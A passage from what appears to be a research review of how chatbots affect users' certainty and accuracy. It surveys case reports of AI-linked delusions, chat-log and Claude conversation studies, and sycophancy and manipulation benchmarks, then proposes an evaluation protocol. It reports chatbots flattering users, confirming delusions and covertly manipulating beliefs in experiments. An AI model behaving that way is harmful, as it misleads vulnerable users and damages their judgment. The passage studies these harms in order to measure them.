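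About nine times as many people reported more certainty as reported less. Sycophancy could explain this difference, but so could correction, because someone whose mistake a chatbot has corrected may say they feel more certain if they are now sure of the new belief. The answers also depend on people's memory of how sure they used to be, and the question as reported concerns beliefs in general, not a particular belief or conversation.

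In the same research, 13.7% of people said they knew someone who had had deeply concerning or reality-distorting interactions with AI. The share of users who have had such interactions could be much lower. If everyone knew 100 people well enough to hear about such things, and cases were spread evenly, a rate of one person in 680 would produce that figure.

### Delusions after long conversations

Psychiatrists define a delusion as a belief that stays fixed despite conflicting evidence, so it is an extreme form of unwarranted certainty. *First Episode Mania with Delusions of Grandeur and Reference* (Østergaard, 2026) describes a man in his twenties with no personal or family history of mental illness. He began using ChatGPT intensely while writing his master's thesis, and gradually turned to it for personal advice.

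Over eight weeks he developed severe mania. He became convinced that he belonged to an international resistance movement and that he had found a way to predict the stock market, which would protect Europe from the US tariffs of April 2025. According to the report, ChatGPT consistently strengthened these beliefs. He contacted several politicians, behaved more and more erratically, and voluntarily entered a psychiatric ward, where staff sedated him against his will. The mania and delusions faded after he left the ward. Seven months later he had no symptoms and was working full-time.

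A case like this establishes that someone with no earlier illness can develop delusions during heavy chatbot use, and it shows how the beliefs grew. As Østergaard concludes, it supports the idea that chatbots can lead to severe delusions, but one case can't show that the chatbot was the cause. A first episode of mania often comes in early adulthood, and mania makes people talkative and full of plans, so heavy chatbot use could be an early symptom as well as a cause. Survey evidence is also consistent with a tendency towards delusions leading people to use chatbots. In *How AI is Reshaping Our Realities*, the Collective Intelligence Project reports that people prone to delusional ideas were more likely to turn to AI to validate beliefs that the people around them had dismissed (a correlation of 0.37).

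Case reports can't provide a rate either. The Human Line Project, a non-profit community for people who have suffered emotional harm from AI, hears only from those who find it and want to talk. Nobody knows how many affected people never get in touch, or how many people use chatbots just as heavily without harm.

Hospital records allow a better estimate of how common the problem is because they include patients who did not have it. In *Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting*, Bergson and colleagues (2026) searched the records of Vanderbilt University Medical Center for words such as "ChatGPT". Three raters then read the notes of patients with psychosis, a condition in which people lose touch with reality, often through delusions or hallucinations. They judged that 28 had psychosis linked to chatbot use. That is 0.013% of the 215,712 people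 who received mental health care there over more than three years, according to Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026).

The true share may be higher, because the search could find only patients whose clinicians had written about AI. It is also a share of people receiving mental health care, not of chatbot users.

In 64% of the 28 cases, the raters classed the chatbot as an "amplifier" that had made existing symptoms worse. They rarely classed it as a "catalyst" that had set off new ones, so the man in Østergaard's report may be unusual. Another 28 patients had delusions about AI but no record of using a chatbot, so a delusion about AI needn't come from talking to one.

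Of the 28 cases linked to chatbots, 24 appeared after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. The researchers connect this with the model's sycophancy. If cases had been spread evenly over the study period, about 16 would have appeared after the release. But ChatGPT also gained many users in those years, and clinicians probably became more likely to ask about it, so the timing is only weak evidence against the model.

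### Chat logs from people who reported harm

Chat logs show what the chatbot and the user wrote, which medical notes mostly leave out. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) analysed 391,562 messages from 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. Some of the logs came through the Human Line Project. About half of the people had developed pseudoscientific theories, such as ones about travelling faster than light.

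The researchers defined 28 behaviours, such as a user expressing a delusion or a chatbot dismissing counterevidence. A language model, Gemini 3 Flash, scored each message from 0 to 10 on how well it matched each definition, with the three previous messages as context. For most behaviours, a score of 7 or more counted as a match.

To check the model, members of the team labelled 560 messages without seeing its scores, with three people judging each message. The model agreed with the majority on 77.9% of them. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.57. A similar measure of agreement among the human raters was 0.61, so the model did almost as well as another person would have. But it could be much less reliable on rare behaviours. When two researchers read all 133 messages that it had flagged as expressing a user's violent thoughts, they confirmed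 only 82.

By these measures, users expressed delusional thinking in 15.5% of their messages, and chatbots attributed grand significance to the user or their ideas in 37.5% of theirs. Chatbots often rephrased and extended what the user had said, then told the user it was unique or important. Over thousands of messages, this might combine the effects of repetition and agreement seen in the psychology experiments, but the logs aren't enough to establish that it did.

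Moore and colleagues report in one place that more than 70% of chatbot messages contained sycophancy, and in another that more than 80% did. Both figures are hard to interpret because their definition of sycophancy includes summarising what the user said, which good listeners also do. They also excluded logs that showed no sign of delusions and had no comparison group of heavy users who came to no harm. Chatbots may have flattered those users just as often.

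Most of the conversations with an identifiable model were with GPT-4o. *DelusionEval* (2026) tested newer models by giving them 677 conversation histories from 18 users who had reported delusional spirals. The newer models still showed behaviours associated with such spirals. This is stronger evidence of how they respond to someone already in a spiral than of whether they would lead someone into one.

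### Reality distortion in ordinary conversations

To find out how common such exchanges are, researchers need conversations from ordinary users. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, studied about 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 with Claude, the chatbot made by Anthropic, where both of the named authors worked. To protect privacy, AI models did the reading. A small model picked out 110,233 conversations for closer analysis, and a larger one, Claude Opus 4.5, rated their "reality distortion potential", meaning how far the exchange could give the user false beliefs:

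- None: the AI gives accurate information and corrects misunderstandings.
- Mild: it lets a doubtful claim pass, for example by saying there has been "a lot of debate" about whether 5G towers cause COVID.
- Moderate: it supports a questionable belief without enough caution, for example by telling a user that clicks and flickers from their television are signs of a neighbour spying on them.
- Severe: it confirms a delusion or supplies made-up information. In one example, a user wants to invest their life savings in Bitcoin according to the phases of the moon, and the AI calls the method a possible "genuine edge".

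Words such as "definitely" in the AI's replies pointed to a higher rating, and objections from the user generally pointed to a lower one. The scale therefore partly reflects how confident the AI sounds, but it doesn't measure how confident the user is.

About 0.076% of conversations, or one in 1,300, were rated severe. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 severe ones. Other chatbots may have quite different rates.

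Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that a user had adopted a false belief, such as telling Claude that it had opened their eyes, or ending a relationship because of the belief. They found such signs in 0.048% of conversations, about one in 2,100. Most of these users kept the belief and expressed no regret. The researchers think the figure is probably a lower bound, because many people who adopt a false belief won't show it in the same conversation.

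They checked the ratings of potential more thoroughly than the signs of adopted beliefs. For 50 conversations, they compared the model's ratings with human ones on seven scales, including reality distortion. The model matched the human rating exactly 74% of the time and came within one level 96% of the time. Coming within one level is a lenient test, because on a four-level scale a model that always answered "mild" would pass it for every rating except "severe".

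For adopted beliefs, the team adjusted the instructions until the model's labels matched their own on a handful of examples. They argue that a classifier prone to false alarms would have flagged many more conversations. The low count does limit the number of false alarms, but 0.048% of 1.5 million is only about 720 conversations. If 300 of those were mistakes, over 40% of the apparent cases would be wrong.

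The findings about how distortion happens are probably more dependable than the exact rates. Among conversations rated moderate or severe, the most common mechanism was sycophantic validation, followed by unjustified precision about things nobody could know. Outright invention was rare. Distortion tended to escalate over a conversation as users sought validation, got it and built on it. This resembles the feedback in Chandra and colleagues' simulations of spiralling belief, in which a chatbot could mislead people without making anything up.

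The most common subject was what another person thought or felt. A user may become certain that an ex-partner still loves them, and neither the chatbot nor the researchers can check whether this is true. The researchers could use the model to identify when Claude had been too sure, but not to determine whether the user was wrong.

In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion got a larger share of thumbs-up ratings than average, as did those in which users appeared to have adopted false beliefs. Yet Tech and Social Cohesion's *Designed to Agree* reports that 77% of participants in the Global Dialogues round on mental health wanted AI to do better at offering other viewpoints and corrections. These were different groups of people, but the contrast suggests that training on users' ratings could give them less correction than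 they say they want.

### Confidence before and after, compared with the truth

Records of real use and experiments have nearly opposite strengths:

| Source | Natural use | Control group | Known answers | User's confidence before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global Dialogues | Yes | No | No | Only as people remember it |
| Case reports and hospital records | Yes, often over weeks | No | Clinicians judge what is delusional | No |
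| Logs from people who reported harm | Yes, often over months | No | Researchers judge what is delusional | No |
| Claude conversations | Yes, one conversation at a time | No | An AI model judges what is plausible | No |
| Experiments on opinions | No | Often | Usually not | Often |
| Experiments with right answers | No | Usually | Yes | Sometimes |

A short experiment can show that a chatbot's replies changed people's certainty, because people are randomly assigned to different replies, but it can't show the effect of eight weeks of use. The logs cover those weeks, but they don't show what the same person would have believed without the chatbot.

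None of the records of real use includes both a user's confidence in specific claims before and after talking to the chatbot and whether those claims were true. Suppose the man in Østergaard's report had estimated each week how likely it was that his method could predict the stock market. A rise from 20% to 99%, while its predictions did no better than chance, would have shown when he became more confident than the evidence justified. Messages give only a rough idea of confidence, because people can write "I've solved it" whether they are 60% sure or certain.

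*Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis*, from the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), describes a plan by UCSF and Stanford researchers to compare patients' chat logs with their mental health histories and treatment records. This comparison could help show whether symptoms began before or after heavy use. To learn how sure patients were of particular claims while they were using the chatbot, the researchers would also have to ask them at the time.

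## What current evaluations of AI influence record

Few studies compare people's confidence with their accuracy. The larger and better-known evaluations of AI influence mostly record things such as what the model writes, which side people take, or what they do next. Unjustified confidence would show up in only some of these.

### Benchmarks that score the model

SycEval, by Fanous and colleagues, is a benchmark (a fixed set of tests for comparing models) that uses questions about mathematics and medicine. According to *FIGS* (2026), which proposes a different test of sycophancy, a model answers a question and a challenger then disputes the answer with increasing force. The challenger starts with a plain contradiction, then adds a claim of expertise, a justification and finally a made-up citation. GPT-4o grades the answers before and after the challenges as right or wrong.

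SycEval counts any switch between right and wrong as sycophancy, including a switch from wrong to right. *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* (Iyer, 2025) gives the overall rate as 58.19%. Only 14.7% of cases were switches from right to wrong, so in about three-quarters of the "sycophantic" cases the model had corrected a mistake. A model that drops a wrong answer only because someone objected may still be sycophantic, but its user ends up with a better answer. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) excludes these corrections by using only the switches from right to wrong.

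The wording of the tests also affects their results. SycEval found more sycophancy when the user objected before the model answered than when they objected afterwards. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) traces most of that difference to whether the objection named a particular answer. The models it tested gave way at every level of pressure, but the paper warns that a small detail of wording can decide which model looks more sycophantic.

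*ELEPHANT* (2025) covers requests for advice, where there may be no right answer. It is based on the sociologist Erving Goffman's concept of "face", the image of themselves that people want others to accept. A model can protect a user's face by affirming what they did or by avoiding a correction they need. The benchmark scores five such behaviours and compares models with humans. The eight models in the first version offered emotional validation in 76% of cases on average, far more often than people did. That rate may be a poor guide to users' certainty, because certainty depended mainly on one-sided facts in Rathje and colleagues' third experiment.

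Some evaluations replace the user with another model. In *AI Pandering*, Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2026) had a DeepSeek model play five political characters, from a populist right-wing activist to a progressive one, in three tones. Each character tried to win a chatbot over on immigration, vaccines and elections, and ended the chat with one codeword if it judged that it had succeeded and another if it gave up. One of the measures is called "factual confidence", but it can't be a real user's confidence, because no human took part. *PARROT* (2025) describes work by Sicilia and colleagues that uses a measure based on the Brier score to study how users' suggestions affect the model's calibration rather than their own.

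### Persuasion experiments

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested how well 19 models could persuade 76,977 British adults on 707 political issues. Several of the researchers work at the UK government's AI Security Institute. Participants rated their agreement with statements about an issue from 0 to 100, talked to a model that was trying to persuade them, and rated the same statements again. The persuasive effect is the difference between their average final rating and that of a control group that had no such conversation.

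The average effect was 9.4 points, but it was 15.2 points among people who initially disagreed with the model's position. The other participants must therefore have moved less than 9.4 points on average. They include people who already agreed with the model, whom a chat could most easily make more confident without changing their opinion.

The researchers asked participants about their "attitude confidence" and used the answers to personalise some of the models' arguments, but the paper does not treat confidence as an outcome. After the chat, participants repeated the stance ratings, explained any change and rated the conversation. Repeating the confidence question at that point would show whether the chat had made them surer.

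Changes in confidence would be worth measuring because the models Hackenburg and colleagues tested persuaded best when they filled their messages with factual claims, and extra information can raise confidence without improving accuracy. Telling the models to concentrate on information made them 27% more persuasive than simply telling them to persuade. Their claims were also less accurate under this instruction. For one version of GPT-4o, 62% were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore measured how many false claims people read, but not how many they came to believe or how firmly.

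Other persuasion studies also measure stance. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) measures how far AI shifts attitudes compared with ordinary people, winners of a persuasion tournament and elite debaters, including four world champions. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) records how 1,035 people rated their beliefs straight after talking to a manipulative chatbot. It notes that such ratings can't separate a lasting change from a passing one, and suggests adding measures of behaviour, such as what people are willing to pay.

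### Google DeepMind's manipulation studies

In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) recorded more kinds of outcome than any of these evaluations. They ran nine studies with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India, on public policy, investments and food supplements. Participants either discussed the topic with Gemini 3 Pro, which secretly argued for one side, or turned over cards with one-sided arguments. In one version, the researchers told the model to use manipulative tactics. In another, they gave it the goal without any tactics and told it not to deceive.

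People rated their belief from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. If they started on the model's side or at 50, the researchers checked whether their belief had "strengthened", for example from 60 to 90. If they started on the other side, the researchers checked whether it had "flipped" across 50.

Strengthening means that a person's position became more extreme, not necessarily that they became more certain. In the investment studies, a move from 60 to 90 means putting 90% of the money into a fund instead of 60%, and someone could do that without being any more certain. If a person moves from 20 to 45 after the model argues for a policy, the flipping measure records no change, even though they have moved most of the way to neutral.

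The researchers also offered people a chance to act. In the policy studies, participants could sign a petition, write a statement if they felt strongly enough, and donate some of a bonus payment. In the investment studies, they could stake a bonus on the plan they had just made, and were told that the bonus would double, stay the same or halve.

This stake comes close to measuring confidence, since people have more reason to bet on a plan they trust. People who had talked to the AI were more likely to bet than people who had read the cards. But willingness to bet also depends on how comfortable someone is with risk. If the three outcomes were equally likely, a $1 stake would return about $1.17 on average, so betting would make sense even for someone with no particular confidence in their plan. And because the researchers had invented the funds, there was no later performance to show whether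 the confidence was justified.

Akbulut and colleagues also provide the best evidence here against judging influence from a model's words alone. In the policy studies, a language model checked the replies for eight manipulative tactics, such as appeals to guilt or false urgency. It found at least one in 30.3% of replies when the researchers had asked for manipulation and in 8.8% when they had not. Yet the two versions did not differ significantly in how often they changed people's beliefs about policy or got them to sign. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change in belief.

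### Studies that do record confidence

*Learning Through Dialogue* (2026) measures changes in political knowledge and in people's confidence in their own understanding, and looks for features of the chatbot's explanations that correlate with each change. This is close to what a study of epistemic harm needs, but confidence in one's understanding is a general impression. To tell whether someone is overconfident, researchers would also need to know how sure that person was of particular answers.

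Rathje and colleagues measured certainty separately from stance. In an early version of their results, summarised by Iyer, a sycophantic chatbot raised certainty by 4.04 percentage points and extremity by 2.68, so measuring extremity alone would have missed the larger change. Conlon and Schwardmann also recorded certainty, and the experiments on films, reasoning puzzles and law school problems compared confidence with accuracy. So researchers already know how to measure confidence, but the experiments that measure it have mostly been much smaller than the largest persuasion studies.

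### System cards and safety frameworks

AI companies publish a system card, a report on tests and risks, with most major models. In the introduction to the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), OpenAI assesses the models for dangerous capabilities in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI's safety overview of the successor model, GPT-6 Astra, reports how safely it responds to harmful or challenging requests. Anthropic describes similar tests of Claude Mythos 5.1 in areas including user wellbeing and bias.

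In its card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports that sycophancy fell markedly from the previous version, while "wet blanket" responses, which are too discouraging, dismissive or moralising, rose slightly. Tracking both is sensible because a chatbot that stops flattering people and starts discouraging them might replace unjustified confidence with unjustified doubt. But both are measures of the model's replies, not of how sure users feel after reading them.

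Google goes further towards measuring effects on people. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* lists harmful manipulation as a misuse risk alongside cyberattacks and weapons. Google DeepMind (2026) describes the risk as people misusing models to "systematically change beliefs and behaviors" in ways that could cause severe harm. The manipulation results in the model card for Gemini 3 Pro came from the methods of Akbulut and colleagues, which shows that a developer can include experiments on human participants in a safety report. Making people far surer of what they already think could reasonably count as changing their beliefs, but a test for strengthened and flipped ratings would not detect it.

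These published results don't settle whether any of the companies also measures users' confidence. They do show what each kind of evaluation can support:

| Evaluation | Recorded about the model | Recorded about the person |
|---|---|---|
| SycEval | Whether it switches between right and wrong answers | Nothing |
| *ELEPHANT* | Five ways of protecting the user's face | Nothing |
| Bisbee and colleagues | Agreement, suggested sources and factual confidence | Nothing, as the main test simulates users |
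| Hackenburg and colleagues | Number and accuracy of claims | Stance, with confidence as an input |
| Akbulut and colleagues | Eight manipulative tactics | Stance and behaviour |
| *Learning Through Dialogue* | Features of its explanations | Knowledge and confidence in one's understanding |
| Rathje and colleagues | Instructed to agree or disagree | Stance and certainty |
| Conlon and Schwardmann | One-sidedness, agreement and flattery | Choices, certainty and, on some tasks, accuracy |

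### One conversation, scored in nine ways

Suppose the supporter of the congestion charge from the opening example talks to a chatbot for twenty minutes. The chatbot praises their thinking and gives them twelve facts, all true and all in favour of the charge. When they dispute a correct figure, the chatbot politely stands by it. Before and after the chat, they take a ten-question quiz about such schemes, rating their confidence in each answer. Afterwards, they sign a petition for the charge.

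| Outcome | Result | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Answers changed under pressure | None | The one-sided choice of facts |
| Validation | Present | Whether the praise affected the user |
| Manipulative tactics | None of the eight | The one-sided choice of facts |
| Accuracy of the chatbot's claims | 12 out of 12 | The arguments it left out |
| Stance | 6 before, 6 after | The rise in certainty |
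| Certainty | 60 before, 90 after | Whether the rise was justified |
| Knowledge | 6 right answers before, 7 after | How sure the user is of the wrong ones |
| Average confidence in quiz answers, minus accuracy | 5 points before (65% − 60%), 20 after (90% − 70%) | Whether the charge is a good policy |
| Behaviour | Signed the petition | Whether they would have signed anyway |

Most of these results make the conversation look harmless, and the knowledge score makes it look useful. The user's accuracy rose by 10 points, but their confidence rose by 25.

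Suppose a different chatbot had explained the evidence on both sides, and the user had got nine answers right with the same 90% confidence. Their stance, certainty and signature could all match those in the table. Only the knowledge score and the comparison of confidence with accuracy would show that this user's confidence was well founded.

### The case for measuring stance

Stance is still worth measuring, and for some purposes it is the best single outcome. Measuring it takes a few simple ratings and no answer key, which is why Hackenburg and colleagues could cover 707 issues. Most of those issues have no agreed answer to score confidence against.

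A common scale also lets researchers compare many models and methods. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that training a model with ten times as much computing power adds about 1.6 points to its persuasive effect. They also found that a conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a message it had written, and that between 36% and 42% of the conversation's effect remained a month later. Comparisons between research teams need more care because their control groups can differ. Hackenburg and colleagues' control group received no persuasion, while Akbulut and colleagues' control group read one-sided cards, so "no difference" in the Akbulut study means only that the AI did no better than the cards.

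Stance ratings can also have more room to change than certainty ratings, since people may already be near the top of the certainty scale on issues they care about, as Velez and Liu's participants were. Hackenburg and colleagues chose issues with moderate public support for their first set, so that ratings could move in either direction.

In an election, a hesitant vote counts as much as a confident one, so someone worried about AI swinging the result has good reason to look first at how many people cross the midpoint of an opinion scale. Kraus's review also found that attitudes help to predict behaviour.

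The link to spending is less consistent. In Akbulut and colleagues' investment studies, the AI changed both how people divided their money and how often they staked their bonus. In the supplement studies, the manipulative version changed which product people preferred but did not significantly affect whether they paid for a trial. Participants in India were more likely than others to commit to action on policy and health, although their beliefs strengthened less often. Researchers who want to know what people will buy or sign therefore have to measure that directly. They could also add a question about certainty next to the stance scale and keep all of the scale's advantages.

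## An evaluation that tracks stance, confidence and accuracy together

Researchers have mostly measured stance, confidence and accuracy in separate studies. An evaluation could track all three in the same people, during a conversation with a chatbot and for some weeks afterwards. The design proposed below draws on the evidence so far. Researchers have already used each of its parts, but the combination is untested.

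### The protocol

Suppose a team wants to know how a chatbot affects people who discuss congestion charges with it. The team would take these steps:

1. Write about 20 factual claims about such charges, half of them true, and about 10 forecasts that will come true or fail within a few months, such as "traffic in the centre will be at least a tenth lower by June".
2. Ask people for their stance on the charge, their certainty about that stance, and their credence in each claim and forecast. Add a few open questions with an "I don't know" button.
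3. A week later, randomly assign each person to one of three groups. One group discusses the charge with the chatbot, one chats with it for the same time about something unrelated, and one spends that time reading an article about the charge.
4. Repeat all the questions straight afterwards.
5. Offer people a chance to act, for instance by signing a real petition for or against the charge.
6. At least two weeks later, repeat the questions without any AI, then tell people the right answers. Score the forecasts when the outcomes are known.

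The evaluation should test the chatbot in the form ordinary users get, because chatbots instructed to flatter or persuade can have much larger effects than standard ones.

The unrelated chat shows how much people's answers change just from using a chatbot and answering the same questions twice. *Just the Facts* (2026), a study of conspiracy beliefs, drew the unrelated topic at random from three (American medical care, firefighters, and cats versus dogs) so the results would not depend on any one of them. In *DeliberationBench* (2026), the control group talked about travel. Half of that study's topics concerned how people interact with chatbots, so simply using one might have changed participants' views.

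Comparing the chatbot with the article shows whether the chatbot does better or worse than something people might have read instead. If both make people equally confident and equally accurate, the effect probably comes from the information and has little to do with AI.

Forecasts are useful because neither the chatbot nor the participant can look up an answer that doesn't exist yet. *Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) used forecasting questions to test language models for a similar reason. But forecasts about a single policy tend to be right or wrong together, so ten of them provide less evidence than ten unrelated ones.

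*The Hidden Puppet Master* asked for belief and confidence on separate scales before and after a chat, so asking for both is practical. The team should also name confidence as a main outcome in its pre-registration, the plan it publishes before collecting data. Researchers who decide afterwards which outcome to emphasise may pick the one with the more striking result. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) analysed how often an AI persuaded people and how far their confidence moved towards its position, but in two of its four experiments the pre-registered hypotheses covered only persuasion.

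The "I don't know" button avoids the need to classify typed answers by hand, as Marcoccia and colleagues had to. They counted blanks and random typing as suspended judgment, but counted "green?" as an answer. They had planned to check their coding with two language models, but both proved unreliable.

To measure behaviour, the team could also use a task from *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026). In one of its experiments, participants wrote one social media post before talking to an AI and another afterwards, and rated how likely they would be to share each publicly. The rating is still a stated intention, so it should supplement the petition rather than replace it.

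The timing follows *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026). Its participants judged 20 moral dilemmas alone, discussed them with a language model a week later, and judged them alone again two weeks after that. The one-week gap before the chat makes people less likely to remember and repeat their first ratings.

Waiting to tell people the right answers leaves anyone the chatbot has misled with false beliefs for longer. That is tolerable for traffic statistics but not for drug doses, so on dangerous topics the team should correct errors on the same day, even though it then can't measure how long they last.

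### Which results would count as harm

The team would compare the chatbot group with the group that had an unrelated chat. Five results would count as epistemic harm:

| Result in the chatbot group | How to measure it |
|---|---|
| Credences further from the truth | A worse average Brier score on the factual claims and forecasts |
| More confident errors | More false claims with a credence of at least 80%, or true ones with a credence of at most 20% |
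| Less ability to tell right answers from wrong ones | A smaller area under the type 2 ROC curve |
| Less suspension of judgment without more accuracy | Fewer "I don't know" answers and no more right answers |
| Unwarranted loss of confidence | Lower credence in true claims, with no matching fall for false ones |

The list leaves out changes in stance because a move for or against the charge is neither better nor worse in itself. It also leaves out rises in certainty. Both are still worth recording because they help predict what people will do next.

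The team should report the five results separately because a chatbot can improve one and worsen another. If it corrects many small mistakes but makes people sure of one dangerous falsehood, the average Brier score could still improve. Only the count of confident errors would show the problem. The team could give more weight to errors that might injure someone.

Suppose people answer 20 open questions and get 8 right and 6 wrong, with 6 "I don't know" answers. After a chat, they answer everything and get 8 right and 12 wrong. They have replaced six "I don't know" answers with six errors, which is a harm. If they had instead got 14 right and 6 wrong, answering every question would have been an improvement.

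Losing confidence can do as much damage as gaining it. Someone who gives 90% credence to ten claims, nine of them true, has a Brier score of 0.09. If a chatbot casts vague doubt on all ten and the person drops to 60% on each, the score worsens to 0.18. *Are You Really Sure?* (2024), a study of people predicting incomes with the help of AI, measured overconfidence and underconfidence separately as well as overall calibration error. An evaluation should do the same, because a chatbot that replaces overconfidence with underconfidence, or the reverse, could otherwise appear to have no effect.

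### Questions without an agreed answer

Some questions, such as whether a charge would cut traffic in a particular city, have an answer that nobody knows yet. Others, such as whether it is fair to charge people for driving to work, may have no answer that everyone could accept.

Evaluators can check whether someone's credences are coherent without knowing the correct answer. Someone's credence that the charge will cut traffic by at least a tenth should be no lower than their credence that it will cut traffic by at least a fifth. Their credences in a claim and its negation should add up to 100%.

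Researchers can also reverse the wording of statements for half of the participants. *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (Pohl, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) did this with statements about topics such as universal basic income. If both halves agree more with their own version after a chat, the chat may have made people readier to agree with anything. Passing these checks is only weak evidence that people's beliefs are accurate, however, since a conspiracy theory can be coherent.

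A more powerful check compares people on opposite sides of a question. Batista and Griffiths suggest asking a chatbot whether films are getting longer "or is it just me?", and then asking the same about films getting shorter. They expect the chatbot to agree both times, though films can't be getting both longer and shorter. The two-sided test applies this idea to users' confidence.

Take a factual question with a yes-or-no answer. Half the participants think the answer is yes, half think it is no, and everyone is 70% confident in their own view. After talking to a chatbot, everyone is 85% confident in the same view. Their Brier scores change as follows:

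| | Before, at 70% | After, at 85% |
|---|---|---|
| People who are right | 0.3² = 0.09 | 0.15² = 0.0225 |
| People who are wrong | 0.7² = 0.49 | 0.85² = 0.7225 |
| Average | 0.29 | 0.3725 |

The people who are wrong have moved further from the truth than the people who are right have moved towards it, so average accuracy falls whichever side is right. Researchers can therefore detect the harm without knowing the answer.

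If p is each person's credence in "yes", and p averages 50% across all participants, then:

average Brier score = 0.25 + average of (p − 0.5)²

The score therefore worsens as people move away from 50% in both directions. The test depends on three conditions:

- Exactly one of the two answers is true, and everyone understands the question in the same way.
- The average credence in "yes" is 50% both before and after the chat. This holds when the two sides are equal in size and equally confident. If the sides differ in size, researchers can weight them equally.
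- The group that had an unrelated chat does not show the same change.

When the two sides differ in size, a general rise in confidence can be an improvement. If 90 people in 100 were right, the same move from 70% to 85% confidence would improve the average score from 0.13 to 0.0925. Weighting the sides equally avoids this problem, but the result then measures how the chatbot treats each side, not whether this population became better informed.

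The two sides must also change by about the same amount. Suppose the "yes" side's confidence in its answer rises to 90% and the "no" side's to 75%. The average score improves slightly, to 0.286, if the answer is yes, but worsens to 0.436 if it is no, so researchers would have to find out the answer to tell whether accuracy had improved.

A simple question about people's initial leanings is enough to divide them into sides. Among Conlon and Schwardmann's participants who did not chat, initial leanings predicted final choices in 29 of 30 tasks.

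The two-sided test fails for pure value questions because there is no outcome to put into the Brier formula. If one person cares most about clean air and another about the cost to low-paid drivers, a good conversation could help each understand why they hold that priority and leave both surer. Someone who thinks moral claims are true or false could still use the formula in principle, but many people would reject that premise. If a chatbot makes both sides surer on a value question, researchers can report that it tends to reinforce whatever its users think, without calling the users miscalibrated.

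*DeliberationBench* offers another standard for policy questions. It compares changes in people's attitudes after chatbot conversations to those in earlier deliberative polls, where ordinary citizens study an issue and discuss it together. If a future poll also recorded certainty, researchers could check whether chatbots make people much surer than a balanced discussion does. This would not establish who was right, and people can reasonably question whether poll participants set the right standard.

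### The martingale test

Someone who is 70% sure of a claim, and expects to be 85% sure after reading about it, should already be 85% sure. A Bayesian can expect new evidence to change their confidence, but the possible rises and falls must balance on average. Mathematicians call a quantity with this property a martingale.

Augenblick and Rabin (2021), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*, built a test on this property that doesn't require any right answers. Write p for someone's credence before the chat and q for their credence afterwards:

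- movement = (q − p)²
- uncertainty reduction = p(1 − p) − q(1 − q)

For a Bayesian, movement and uncertainty reduction are equal on average. Suppose a group starts at 70%, and half go up to 85% while half go down to 55%. Movement is 0.0225 for everyone. Uncertainty falls by 0.0825 for those who went up and rises by 0.0375 for those who went down, so the average reduction is also 0.0225 and the group passes the test. If everyone goes up to 85%, movement is still 0.0225 but uncertainty falls by 0.0825, so the group has become much surer than its movement justifies.

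He et al. use a simpler version, which checks whether people's starting credences predict which way they will move. They calculate the slope of a line relating the change in credence to the starting credence. In the two-sided example, credence in "yes" rises from 70% to 85% on one side and falls from 30% to 15% on the other, which gives a slope of 0.75. For a Bayesian, the slope would be zero on average.

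They applied this measure to the written reasoning of language models, using another model to judge the confidence expressed at each step. The slope was positive in 51 of 54 tests of step-by-step reasoning, meaning that the models tended to move further in the direction they already leaned. On forecasting questions, models with slopes further from zero had worse Brier scores. This suggests that the measure is related to accuracy, but they did not test it on people.

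People don't behave like perfect Bayesians even without a chatbot. In the 2019 version of Augenblick and Rabin's paper, more than 3,000 forecasters gave repeated predictions about nearly 300 geopolitical events, and their beliefs moved 20% more than their reduction in uncertainty justified. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) found that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence. A score for chatbot users therefore means little without scores from the other two groups.

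The test's most serious limitation for research on chatbots is that an ideal user misled by a sycophantic chatbot would pass it. In the marble example, users start with a credence of 60%. About 60 in 100 end up close to 100%, and the other 40 end up close to 0%. Movement averages 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24, and uncertainty falls from 0.24 to almost zero, so the two match. The test checks whether people responded sensibly to the evidence as they understood it, but it can't detect whether a chatbot selected that evidence to suit them.

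The two-sided test would detect this case. If equal groups started at 60% on opposite sides, their average Brier score would worsen from 0.26 to about 0.5.

Other limitations affect how researchers can use the martingale test:

- It assumes that people's starting credences are right on average. If most people share a misconception, a good teacher will move them all in the same direction, and they will fail the test because they have learned something.
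- It can't detect anything in people who start at exactly 50%. A group of newcomers who all went from 50% to 75% would pass.
- Someone who ignores all the evidence passes, because neither their credence nor their uncertainty changes.
- It can't show too little movement in one person's record, since a rational person may happen to receive a long run of small confirmations. Augenblick and Rabin suggest a total movement of at least 3 before using their main test. With changes of 15 points, that takes 134 pairs of ratings.
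- Random error in the ratings makes people look as if they are overreacting. Errors with a standard deviation of 10 points add about 0.02 to the average gap between movement and uncertainty reduction. In the group that all went to 85%, this would hide a third of the gap of 0.06.

Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains*, showed that random error also distorts the slope used by He and colleagues, and worked out a correction for both measures. After applying it, they found that language models choosing laboratory experiments overreacted to new data, the opposite of what He and colleagues had found. The tasks were very different, so both findings may be right, and a result from one setting may not hold in another.

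Given these limitations, a failed martingale test is better used as a reason to look more closely at a chatbot than as proof of harm.

### Ways the measurements could mislead

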